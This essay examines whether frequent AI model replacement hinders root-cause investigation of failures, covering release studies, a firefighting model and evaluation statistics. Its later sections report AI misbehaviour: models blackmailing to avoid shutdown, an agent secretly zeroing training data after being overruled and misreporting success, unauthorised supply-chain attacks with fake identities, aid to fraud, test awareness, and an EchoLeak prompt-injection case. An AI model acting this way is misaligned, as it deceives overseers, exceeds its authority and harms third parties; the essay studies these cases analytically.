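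Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, used data from 2010 and 2011 to compare Firefox versions from before and after the switch to rapid releases. They measured how often the browser crashed, how long it typically ran before crashing, and how many bugs people reported after release. Users of the rapid versions did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser typically ran for less time before crashing.

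These results support the claim that developers can release more often without producing many more faults, and can repair faults sooner. They do not show that quality improved overall. The study is also a before-and-after comparison of one project, so other changes at Mozilla in those two years could account for some of the difference. In an extension of the study, *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*, Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014) noted that shorter cycles put developers and testers under more pressure.

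Later research complicates the finding about speed. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013) describes one study that found rapid releases slow down bug fixing and another that found they speed it up. Even in the second study, developers fixed a smaller proportion of the bugs. A team can look faster on average by fixing the easy bugs and leaving the difficult ones, which may be the ones that most need investigation.

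A finished fix also has to reach users. Alencar da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of rapid release cycles on the integration delay*, report from their earlier work that 98% of fixed issues in the rapidly releasing Firefox missed at least one release before developers included them. They suggest the time needed to integrate code may be the cause. The same could easily happen with AI models, where the next version may come out too early to contain the fix. GPT-5.2 came out about four weeks after GPT-5.1, so OpenAI had probably finished most of GPT-5.2's training before users had reported many of GPT-5.1's faults.

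### Surveys of software teams

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about how often they release changes, how many releases fail and how quickly the teams recover. For years it found that teams that released most often also tended to have the most stable software. This counts against the idea that releasing faster must make software less reliable, although well-run teams may simply be better at both.

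The evidence on AI coding tools is less favourable to this view. In its 2024 report, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery. It suggested that programmers using AI write more code at a time, so each release contains larger changes. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with less stability. These are associations in what people reported about their own teams, so they cannot establish that AI caused the instability. If DORA's explanation is right, the benefit of frequent releases depends on keeping each one small.

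### Repairing a fault and explaining it

The main objection to this evidence is that it mostly measures repair. Khomh and colleagues measured how quickly developers fixed bugs, and DORA measures how quickly teams restore service. A team can do well on both measures without finding out why anything went wrong. Undoing a release, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in 2025, can stop a failure before anyone understands its cause.

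Even when only one change could have caused a failure, that change may be the trigger and not the root cause. Suppose the developer of the clinic's dose calculator makes a single change, which allows nurses to type weights with a decimal comma. Ten-fold overdoses begin that day and stop when the developer undoes the change. But the training data still has missing commas, as it did before the change, and they will cause trouble again when someone pastes in a record from another hospital.

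Defenders can reply that quick repair limits the harm while the investigation continues, and that investigators who know the trigger know where to start. In the clinic, an engineer would test how the model reads commas and then examine the training data. Defenders can also point out that developers can turn a failure into a permanent test even if nobody has explained it. Every later version has to pass that test, which gives some protection if the fault comes back.

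OpenAI's work on its long-running model supports this reply to some extent. The company identified a weakness in how its models remembered instructions and trained the model to correct it, rather than only blocking the actions it had seen. But it also introduced new monitoring and other safeguards before it restored access, and a developer that makes several repairs together cannot easily tell which one worked. OpenAI also acknowledged that a replay may not reproduce the same misbehaviour, because the model's actions vary and the company could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly.

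Some failures remain unexplained even after the developer investigates. An unreleased model in the Astra family inserted instructions unrelated to its task into 27 of its own summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found no obvious way this would have earned the model a higher reward in training, according to Mediafax. The company still reported the behaviour under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it introduced on 16 September 2026. Before then, it had often held such findings until it had several to report together, or added them to the documentation for a new model, according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The framework allows OpenAI to publish a report before it has solved the problem, so outsiders can learn of a fault in the current model before the next one is released.

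## The view that frequent replacement prevents root-cause learning

Critics of rapid replacement argue that a developer who is always preparing the next model has little opportunity or reason to find out why the last one failed. They can still accept that frequent releases help developers repair faults quickly. Their argument draws on recent work about investigating AI incidents and on older research into manufacturers that kept launching products with avoidable faults.

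### What an investigation needs

To establish a root cause, investigators need evidence from the time of the failure and must be able to reproduce the failure. They then have to remove the suspected cause and check that the failure stops. This requires people with time for the work and someone with the authority to change the next design based on the findings. Replacing the model can interfere with each of these.

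*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly investigators lose it. Data in the memory of the chips that run a model can vanish between one request and the next. The full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any documents the system retrieved, usually disappears with the request unless someone has set up logging. Logs last longer, and the weights and training data last longest. The provider therefore often holds the evidence that best explains a failure, and the people first affected cannot get to it.

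*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Under these policies, logs expire whether or not a successor comes out. But someone has to ask for an extension in time, and people may be less likely to ask if they expect the developer to replace the model soon.

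Reproducing a failure can require the same model version and surrounding software. In the clinic, an engineer would need the version that misread 72,5 kg, along with that day's system prompt and filter settings. Because outsiders often cannot tell whether the provider has since changed any of these, Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped record of which version and configuration produced a given behaviour. Researchers already face a milder form of this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study produced with the help of several AI models, warns that exact replication may not be feasible because developers have updated or superseded those models.

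Retraining a model without the suspected cause of a failure can take more computing power than any other step in finding the root cause. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI undid in 2025 had made the model excessively flattering, and Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to how it used user feedback, memory and newer data. If there were only three changes, a full test would compare all eight combinations. OpenAI would already have had the versions with none and with all three, so it would have needed to train six more. Undoing the whole update required none of this training. A developer about to replace a model anyway may not want to use computing power on six variants of the old one.

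An investigation can also find the cause of a failure too late to change the next model. Suppose the engineer discovers the deleted commas when that model is nearly finished. Someone then has to decide whether to delay it or leave the fault in place until the one after. When releases are only weeks apart, most findings will come this late. An engineer who cannot delay a release can only write a report and hope that the team working on a later model reads it.

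Some causes of failure are organisational, and replacing the model does not change them. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also draws on past disasters, attributes the harms of AI to interactions between people, technology, incentives and governance. Neither argument depends on how often a company releases models. But if nobody at the clinic's supplier is responsible for checking number formats, retraining the model will not fix that, and a good score from the new model may make the gap harder to notice.

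### How firefighting spreads from one product to the next

An investigation also needs people who are free to do it. Repenning, Gonçalves and Black spent more than five years studying product development at large American manufacturers. In *Past the Tipping Point* (2001), they use "firefighting" to mean the unplanned use of staff to fix problems discovered late in a product's development.

One company they observed started a product, which they call Project X, later than it should have. The team rushed the early work and then found serious design flaws in the prototypes. Developers worked almost non-stop for months, the product launched on time and the company was pleased with the result. But some of the engineers had come from other projects, and nobody changed those projects' schedules to allow for it. Those products went into detailed design with too little preparation, and then needed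 rescuing too.

Repenning (2001) modeled this pattern mathematically in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*. In the model, a company launches one product in each cycle while it does early work on the next, such as finding out what customers need. This early work reduces mistakes in later design, but the company can skip it. When staff are short, the company prioritizes the product closest to launch. The next product then gets less early work and develops more faults, so it needs more staff as its own launch approaches.

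In a simplified version, the share of early work that the company completes in cycle *s* is:

f(s) = (K − D / (1 − P)) / C, where P = a + b × (1 − f(s − 1))

K is the staff time available in a cycle, D is the number of design tasks and C is the amount of early work. P is the probability of getting a design task wrong. It equals *a* if the company did all the early work for that product in the previous cycle, and rises to *a* + *b* if it did none. Dividing D by (1 − P) accounts for staff having to redo failed tasks, which they may get wrong again. The share f(s) cannot go below 0 or above 1.

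### A worked example over three releases

These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. An AI developer has 100 staff-weeks for each release. Each release involves 60 design tasks that take one staff-week each, and the next release needs 20 staff-weeks of early work. The developer gets 20% of design tasks wrong if it did all the early work and 50% if it did none. In a normal cycle, the design tasks take 75 staff-weeks including repeats, which leaves 25, five more than the early work needs.

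During the first cycle, a serious failure in a model already in use requires an urgent patch. The table compares a patch that takes 10 staff-weeks with one that takes 15. The patch happens only once, and the workload returns to normal in the second cycle.

| Release | 10-week patch: weeks spent on the patch and current release | 10-week patch: early work done for the next | 15-week patch: weeks spent on the patch and current release | 15-week patch: early work done for the next |
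|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 75% | 90.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 82.8 | 86% | 92.3 | 38% |
| 3 | 79.1 | 100% | 97.5 | 13% |

The developer is back to normal by the third release after the 10-week patch, but after the 15-week patch things get worse with each release. The fourth would need about 112 weeks of design work, so the developer would have to ship it with known faults and do no early work on the fifth. The tipping point is about 61% of the early work, which corresponds to a patch of just under 13 weeks. Repenning found the same kind of threshold in his own simulations, in which the company recovered from a one-off 20% increase in work but not from a 25% increase.

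More frequent releases can make a developer more vulnerable to this. Suppose the developer releases twice as often and halves the size of each release, so each cycle has 50 staff-weeks, 30 design tasks and 10 weeks of early work. It copes just as well in normal times. But a 10-week patch now leaves only 2.5 weeks for early work, or 25% of what the next release needs, and the developer does not recover. This assumes that emergencies stay the same size when releases get smaller. If emergencies shrank in proportion, as defenders of frequent releases would expect, the developer would be no worse off.

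Applying the model to AI requires some care. The early work in Repenning's model consists of tasks such as recording customers' requirements, and he does not discuss investigations of past failures. But investigations share the two features that matter in the model: a company can skip them when staff are short, and most of the benefit goes to later products. Repenning also assumes fixed launch dates, whereas OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that an AI developer can stop work when it considers the risk serious enough. Repenning and colleagues recommend skipping a release as one remedy, but they warn that postponing one product without changing the rest of the schedule does not help, because staff then have two products to finish in the next cycle.

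Managers may not notice that they have passed the tipping point. Moving staff to a troubled product improves it quickly and visibly, while the damage to later products can take years to appear. By then the original emergency is over, and managers who see staff neglecting early work tend to blame them for the decline.

### The incentive to patch

Even a developer with enough staff to investigate a fault may decide not to. If a successor is due in six weeks, a patch has to work for only six weeks, or somewhat longer for customers who keep using the old model. An investigation costs more than a patch and might finish after most users have moved on, and the successor might not have the fault. Much of the benefit of an explanation would also go to others, including competitors who use similar training data.

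The developer is left mostly with future failures that never happen. Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe the difficulty in their title, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. A senior manager told Repenning and colleagues that his company made heroes of engineers who pushed through last-minute changes and placed no value on routine testing months in advance. An AI company could easily do the same by praising the team that stops a public failure overnight and giving little attention to the engineer who later finds the deleted commas.

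*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) argues for planned testing instead of fixing faults as they appear, and identifies two assumptions behind the reactive approach. The first is that the number of errors is limited and all of them will eventually be found. The second is that any backlog of known errors is temporary, as it often is in ordinary software, where the backlog peaks after a launch and clears after a few updates. Both assumptions are more plausible for a product that stays broadly the same. If each new model brings its own faults, a developer that releases one every ten weeks may start a new backlog before clearing the last.

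Developers also face less pressure to investigate because outsiders have difficulty telling a patch from a full repair. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. The public notices described what had happened but left out details that would show why the assistant obeyed the email. To judge whether the fix was adequate, investigators would need the assistant's logs, records of its reasoning and a history of changes to its defences. Microsoft may have a full explanation internally. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have complete access to their own systems but poor incentives to share some of what they find, and may not use the best available methods of analysis.

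Julia Powles, the UCLA law professor, told Axios that relying on companies' internal checks had made the industry "paradigmatically reckless" and left people who study, regulate or seek redress from it at a great disadvantage. She was not discussing the speed of releases, but outsiders rely on companies' internal checks for patches too. If a company decides that a patch is enough, there may be no outsider who can insist on an explanation. Mark Finlayson, the computer scientist who spoke of research having a short shelf life, told Axios that companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". That is reasonable if users mainly need the problems to stop, but a company that works this way can be very responsive to criticism and still learn little about what caused the problems.

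### The reply that turnover need not cause the loss

Defenders of rapid turnover can answer that releasing new models does not by itself prevent root-cause learning. A developer can keep a model's weights after withdrawing it from public use, as Anthropic has promised to do. It can also keep the relevant logs and have a few people continue studying the old failure while everyone else works on newer models.

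Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show what such a developer could achieve. A financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider has saved the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour with high confidence to examples someone had planted in the data. The firm has only its own logs and documents, and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator learns that the provider has already updated the model, and can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but not whether the cause was in the model or in what the model was given to read.

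Replacing the model hampered the regulator much more than the provider. Old versions may even help a provider, because comparing a faulty model with an earlier one that worked is a recognised way to look for the cause. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that such methods are often approximate in large models, and nobody has yet evaluated their proposed procedure across many real investigations.

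Engineers in other fields also manage systems that change while in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists changing models as one difficulty in measuring reliability. It proposes formal control of changes and rules for when a change should trigger new tests, which allow releases to continue.

Repenning's model supports the reply too. If a company has enough staff to finish its products even when it has skipped the early work, firefighting always dies out. In the worked example, this would take more than 120 staff-weeks per release, compared with the 95 the developer needs when everything goes well. Repenning notes the irony that a company with that many staff gains nothing from working efficiently. A smaller reserve would still let the developer absorb larger emergencies, though not all of them.

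The reply shows that a developer can keep learning while replacing its models quickly. Critics can respond that competition leads companies to release models frequently and also discourages them from keeping staff free to investigate failures, so in practice fast turnover and neglected investigations may go together. They can also point out that the reply covers only what the developer learns. A hospital or regulator that loses access to the old model benefits from the developer's copy only if the developer lets it use that copy.

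### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Comparing similar failures from different points in the release cycle would help settle the matter. If replacement itself prevents learning, developers should explain a smaller share of the failures that occur shortly before a new release than of those that occur just after one, even when they have kept the evidence and have enough staff. If the reply is right, the date of the next release should make little difference under those conditions. Developers could check this by recording when each investigation began and ended, whether it found a cause, and why it stopped. Published investigation times are less useful because they leave out abandoned investigations.

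The firefighting model also predicts that after a large emergency, a developer past its tipping point will spend more time on late fixes with each release, even though its planned workload is back to normal. If that time falls back to its earlier level within a few releases, the developer has recovered. Recurring faults would be weaker evidence. A cause that survives in several successive models shows that the developer failed to remove it, but fast turnover may not be the reason.

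OpenAI's pauses in 2026 gave staff more time before the next release, but they are a weak test of this view. The company paused in response to serious problems, which would probably have attracted more investigators whatever the schedule. A longer gap between releases that a developer had planned for some unrelated reason would be a fairer test.

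## Whether failures disappear in the next version

The arguments about turnover depend partly on what actually happens to a known failure when the next version comes out. The failure may disappear, become rarer, change form, or get worse. A new model differs from the old one in many ways, so a single release can produce all four outcomes for different failures.

Telling these outcomes apart requires a fair comparison between versions. Such comparisons are hard to make, and one of the first well-known attempts was flawed.

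### How GPT-4 seemed to forget prime numbers

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test they asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told it to reason step by step before answering yes or no. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI was making GPT-4 worse, and the result seemed to prove it.

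The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tested composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version usually called them prime too, while the June version usually called any number composite. On their reading, neither version could recognise a prime number, and the update had only changed which answer the model tended to give.

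Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and composites. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, barely above the 50% that giving the same answer every time would score. The March version did better than Narayanan and Kapoor's reading would suggest, so the update may have done some real damage. But the drop was 33 percentage points instead of 95, and Chen and colleagues attributed part of it to the June version being less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step.

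The study's programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as supplied fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test did not check whether the code itself was correct.

In both tests, a change in how the model habitually answered looked like a loss of ability. Such a change can also look like an improvement. Suppose the next version of the clinic's dose calculator refuses every weight that contains a comma. The ten-fold overdoses would stop, but the calculator still couldn't read decimal commas, and nurses who typed them would get no dose. Testers can guard against this by including cases that call for different answers and by counting what a model gets right as well as what it gets wrong.

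### Anthropic's blackmail tests

The clearest case of a failure that disappeared comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company tested models in fictional situations where they could act on their own, for example by sending emails. In the best-known scenario, models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation.

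Anthropic also considered two possible causes. Its later training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a vast amount of text, might have accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour. Or the model might have picked up the behaviour from the original text, and later training might have failed to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of this training on a smaller model, the bad behaviour fell only slightly before levelling off.

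In a post on X quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic said it believed the original cause of the behaviour was internet text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The experiment with the smaller model suggests that the safety training was too weak to remove the behaviour, but does not show which texts produced it. To test its explanation directly, Anthropic would have to train a model without texts that portray AI this way.

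The experiments on remedies are more informative. Anthropic trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

- Examples of a model behaving well in situations very like the tests reduced the average rate from 22% to 15%.
- The same kind of examples, rewritten so that the model also discussed its values and ethics, reduced it to 3%.
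- Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much training text, although they were much less like the tests.

In a separate experiment, documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This fits the explanation about evil AIs in internet text, but it would also fit others, since a remedy can work without acting on the original cause.

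Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why a good result on one test is not enough to conclude that a failure has been fixed. Anthropic trained it on artificial scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. The blackmail test alone would have shown little difference between Sonnet 4.5 and those models, even though Sonnet 4.5's fix was narrower.

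There is good evidence that this failure is gone in the later models, because they also improved on a broader assessment that did not resemble the blackmail scenario. However, Anthropic says its methods cannot rule out every situation in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

### Factual errors in GPT-5

More often, a failure becomes rarer without disappearing. For example, OpenAI claims that GPT-5 makes about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o, and it published enough detail to interpret the figure.

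OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety testing document released with the model, describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as mainly two models: a fast one that succeeded GPT-4o, and a slower one that reasons before it answers and succeeded o3. OpenAI gave all four models requests typical of real ChatGPT use, with web search turned on, and had another language model check the answers for errors. The first three rows of the table come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last two come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access.

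| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one major factual error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Factual claims containing an error | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| SimpleQA: correct answers | 44% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| SimpleQA: wrong answers | 52% | 47% | 46% | 40% |

The share of answers with at least one major error fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, a reduction of 44%, which OpenAI's announcement rounded to about 45%. The share of individual claims that were wrong fell by only 26%. Part of the difference may be due to the fast GPT-5 model making fewer claims per answer, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. Based on the figures in the table, wrong claims per answer fell from about 1.0 to about 0.6, and roughly two-fifths of that fall came from making fewer claims.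 Users may well prefer shorter answers, but shortening answers is a different improvement from making the claims more accurate.

The SimpleQA results for OpenAI's smaller reasoning models show the effect of habit even more clearly. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. Its successor, the small version of GPT-5, got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half of them. The newer model showed no gain in knowledge on this test, and possibly a small loss, but the drop in wrong answers is a real improvement for most people. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown a slight decline.

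The 45% figure calls for caution for two main reasons. OpenAI produced it using private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The checking model also agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to be the better fact-checker, but this was again the company's own judgement. Even if the figure is accurate, about one in nine of the fast model's answers still contained a major error.

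The same document reports that excessive flattery, which had led OpenAI to undo a GPT-4o update earlier in 2025, also became rarer. On a fixed set of conversations, the fast model's flattery score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. OpenAI had used a similar score as a reward during training, so the model may have learned what the scoring rewarded. A preliminary comparison on live traffic, which is better evidence, found that flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

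OpenAI also trained the reasoning model to admit when it could not do a task. The largest gains came on tests that closely matched this training. When researchers removed the image that a question was about, o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time and GPT-5 9%. With a broken browsing tool, the figures were 61% and 11%. On AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether models recognise questions they cannot answer, o3 recognised 44% of such questions and GPT-5 53%. The tests differ in difficulty, so the figures are not directly comparable, but this pattern would be expected if the training carried over only partly to unfamiliar cases.

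In the same release, GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on OpenAI's harder tests for threatening hate speech and for sexually exploitative content, although staff who reviewed the latter considered the failures low in severity. It was also worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, for example by asking for secret text the model was supposed to protect. OpenAI promised fixes for both. The claim that GPT-5 fixed GPT-4o's problems was therefore only partly true.

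### Failures that change form

A model that no longer fails an old test may fail a new one. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures a year after the blackmail results. They invented workplace situations, ran current models in them with simulated colleagues, and adjusted the situations until something interesting happened.

In one scenario, a model works as the main research agent on a project at an AI company. The agent has objected to a training method the team wants to use, because the method could remove a model's ability to report on itself, but the project leader has overruled the objection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the method's required data with zeros, so the training ran normally but did not have the intended effect. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader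 asked detailed questions.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. The five Claude models never hid anything in their 100 runs, but they often stopped or altered the work without permission and told the team afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5.

These figures show no steady improvement from one version to the next. The drop from 13 to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 2 to 5 could easily be. Lynch and colleagues warn against using 20 runs to rank models, partly because they developed the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate might have failed more often in a slightly different version of the scenario.

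The comparison did not include Claude Opus 4, the model that had resorted to blackmail so often, so it does not show that blackmail gave way to other kinds of insubordination. Interfering with the training run could be an old fault that Opus 4 shared but nobody had tested for, or it could have appeared later. To find out, researchers would have to run the old model on the new test as well as the new model on the old test, which they seldom do.

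In the fraud scenario from the same work, GPT-5.5 behaved differently from one run to another. A company founder asks an AI agent to send investors a final payment notice, with figures that conceal $35,000 he has paid himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice and later removed the payment from a file, but refused to falsify the minutes of a board meeting. In another, it refused to send the notice. A tester who tried the scenario once could have reported either that GPT-5.5 helps with fraud or that it does not.

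### Attacks that became more common

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Before the model's public release, AISI gave it a legitimate security task and tested whether it would attack software outside the agreed limits by tampering with code that other programs depend on (a supply-chain attack).

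GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never completed one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

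Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Counting only requests for permission would have made Astra look more careful than both older models.

The attacks took place entirely inside the simulation. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the results describe how the model behaves without safeguards that the public product has. Help Net Security reports that AISI's main reservation is that a model may act differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated. AISI still thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

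The increase could mean that Astra is more likely to attempt attacks, or that it is better at completing them. OpenAI described Astra as a significant step up in finding and exploiting security flaws, and a more capable model will complete more of its attacks even if it is no more likely to attempt them. Comparing how often each model began an attack would help separate the two explanations. People whose software was attacked would care more about whether the attack succeeded than about which explanation was right.

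OpenAI, by contrast, said that in its own tests GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be correct, because their tests put the models in different situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had built after training, and how one of them related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". If Astra's training covered situations like those in OpenAI's test, the model could have learned to behave in them without learning to behave in AISI's simulation, as happened with Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail.

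### The successor that OpenAI shelved

Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported at the end of September that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its next Astra model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had become less honest and had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's checks worked in this case, and the public never received the worse model. But released successors are better partly because developers hold back versions they find to be worse, so comparing only released models makes retraining look better than it is. Developers do not have to announce the versions they hold back.

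GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety rules), and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

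Leaving out obstacles is a form of dishonesty, so some of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults may have survived in its replacement. The omissions may instead be a separate fault, since the two models could have failed different honesty tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Its unchanged scores are therefore somewhat less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

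### Harmful answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o

Another reported regression concerns users in distress. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, whose conversations with a teenager had already led to a lawsuit over his death. Tom Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's.

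The results are less conclusive than Landymore made them sound in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, which treated the question as settled. GPT-5 failed on 53% of the prompts and GPT-4o on 43%. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from GPT-5 being about 3 percentage points better to its being about 22 points worse. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would be more precise. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if GPT-5 failed on all 52 prompts where GPT-4o had failed and on 11 more, but quite a likely one if GPT-5 failed on 40 new prompts and GPT-4o on 29 that GPT-5 handled well.

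OpenAI had trained earlier models to refuse dangerous requests outright, but trained GPT-5 to give as helpful an answer as it safely could, an approach OpenAI calls "safe completion". MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that the NGO blamed this change, saying the new method prevents unsafe answers less effectively. OpenAI credits the same method with GPT-5's improvement on requests for illegal advice. Both could be right, since giving general information may be safer than a clumsy refusal on one subject and more dangerous on another.

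OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect changes it had made to ChatGPT earlier that month, including an updated GPT-5 that was better at recognising signs of distress. This is the obsolescence argument applied to a two-month-old model, and the updated version kept the same name. In the same month OpenAI published results on new mental-health tests built around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", thereby accepting that those models had weaknesses in this area. It also warned that error rates on such difficult cases do not represent ordinary use, and the same caution applies to the 120 prompts.

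### What a developer would have to show

Before saying that a failure is fixed, a developer should repeat the original case with the same settings and surrounding software, then try variants of it. For the dose calculator, the variants should include weights without commas, to check that it has not simply started refusing more requests. Anthropic's experience suggests that some cases should be quite unlike anything in the training, because those were the cases that distinguished Sonnet 4.5 from its successors.

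Each test also needs enough runs. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 runs, so the developer needs 299 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

| Runs with no failures | Failure rate that can be ruled out with 95% confidence |
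|---|---|
| 20 | 14% or more |
| 100 | 3% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |
| 29,956 | 0.01% or more |

If one failure occurs, the developer needs 473 runs in total, with no other failures, to reach the same conclusion that the failure rate is below 1%. A smaller test can miss a much higher rate. For example, GPT-5.5 made no attacks in AISI's simulations. The percentages for the other two models are consistent with 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, its true attack rate could still be about 6%, about the same as Sol's observed rate.

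The calculation applies only to the conditions of the test. Three hundred clean runs may also be weak evidence of a fix if the failure was already rare. If the old model failed once in 1,000 runs, it would get through 300 runs without a failure about 74% of the time, so a clean result would not show that the new model was any better. The developer needs to know how often the old version failed, and should preferably run both versions side by side.

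Finally, the developer has to check that nothing else has become worse. A common mistake is to treat a difference that is not statistically significant as no difference at all. The GPT-5 card attributes several small declines to "natural noise" on this basis. That may be correct, but a small test will often miss a real decline. It is better to decide in advance how large a decline would be acceptable, and then run enough tests to rule out a larger one. If both versions fail 5% of the time on some other task, the developer needs about 2,600 runs of each to be 95% confident that the new one is not worse by a full percentage point.

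Developers can't check every one of a model's behaviours for decline in a new version, but they can test those where a decline would do the most harm and publish how large a decline each test could have missed.

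## Whether causes are found before the next release

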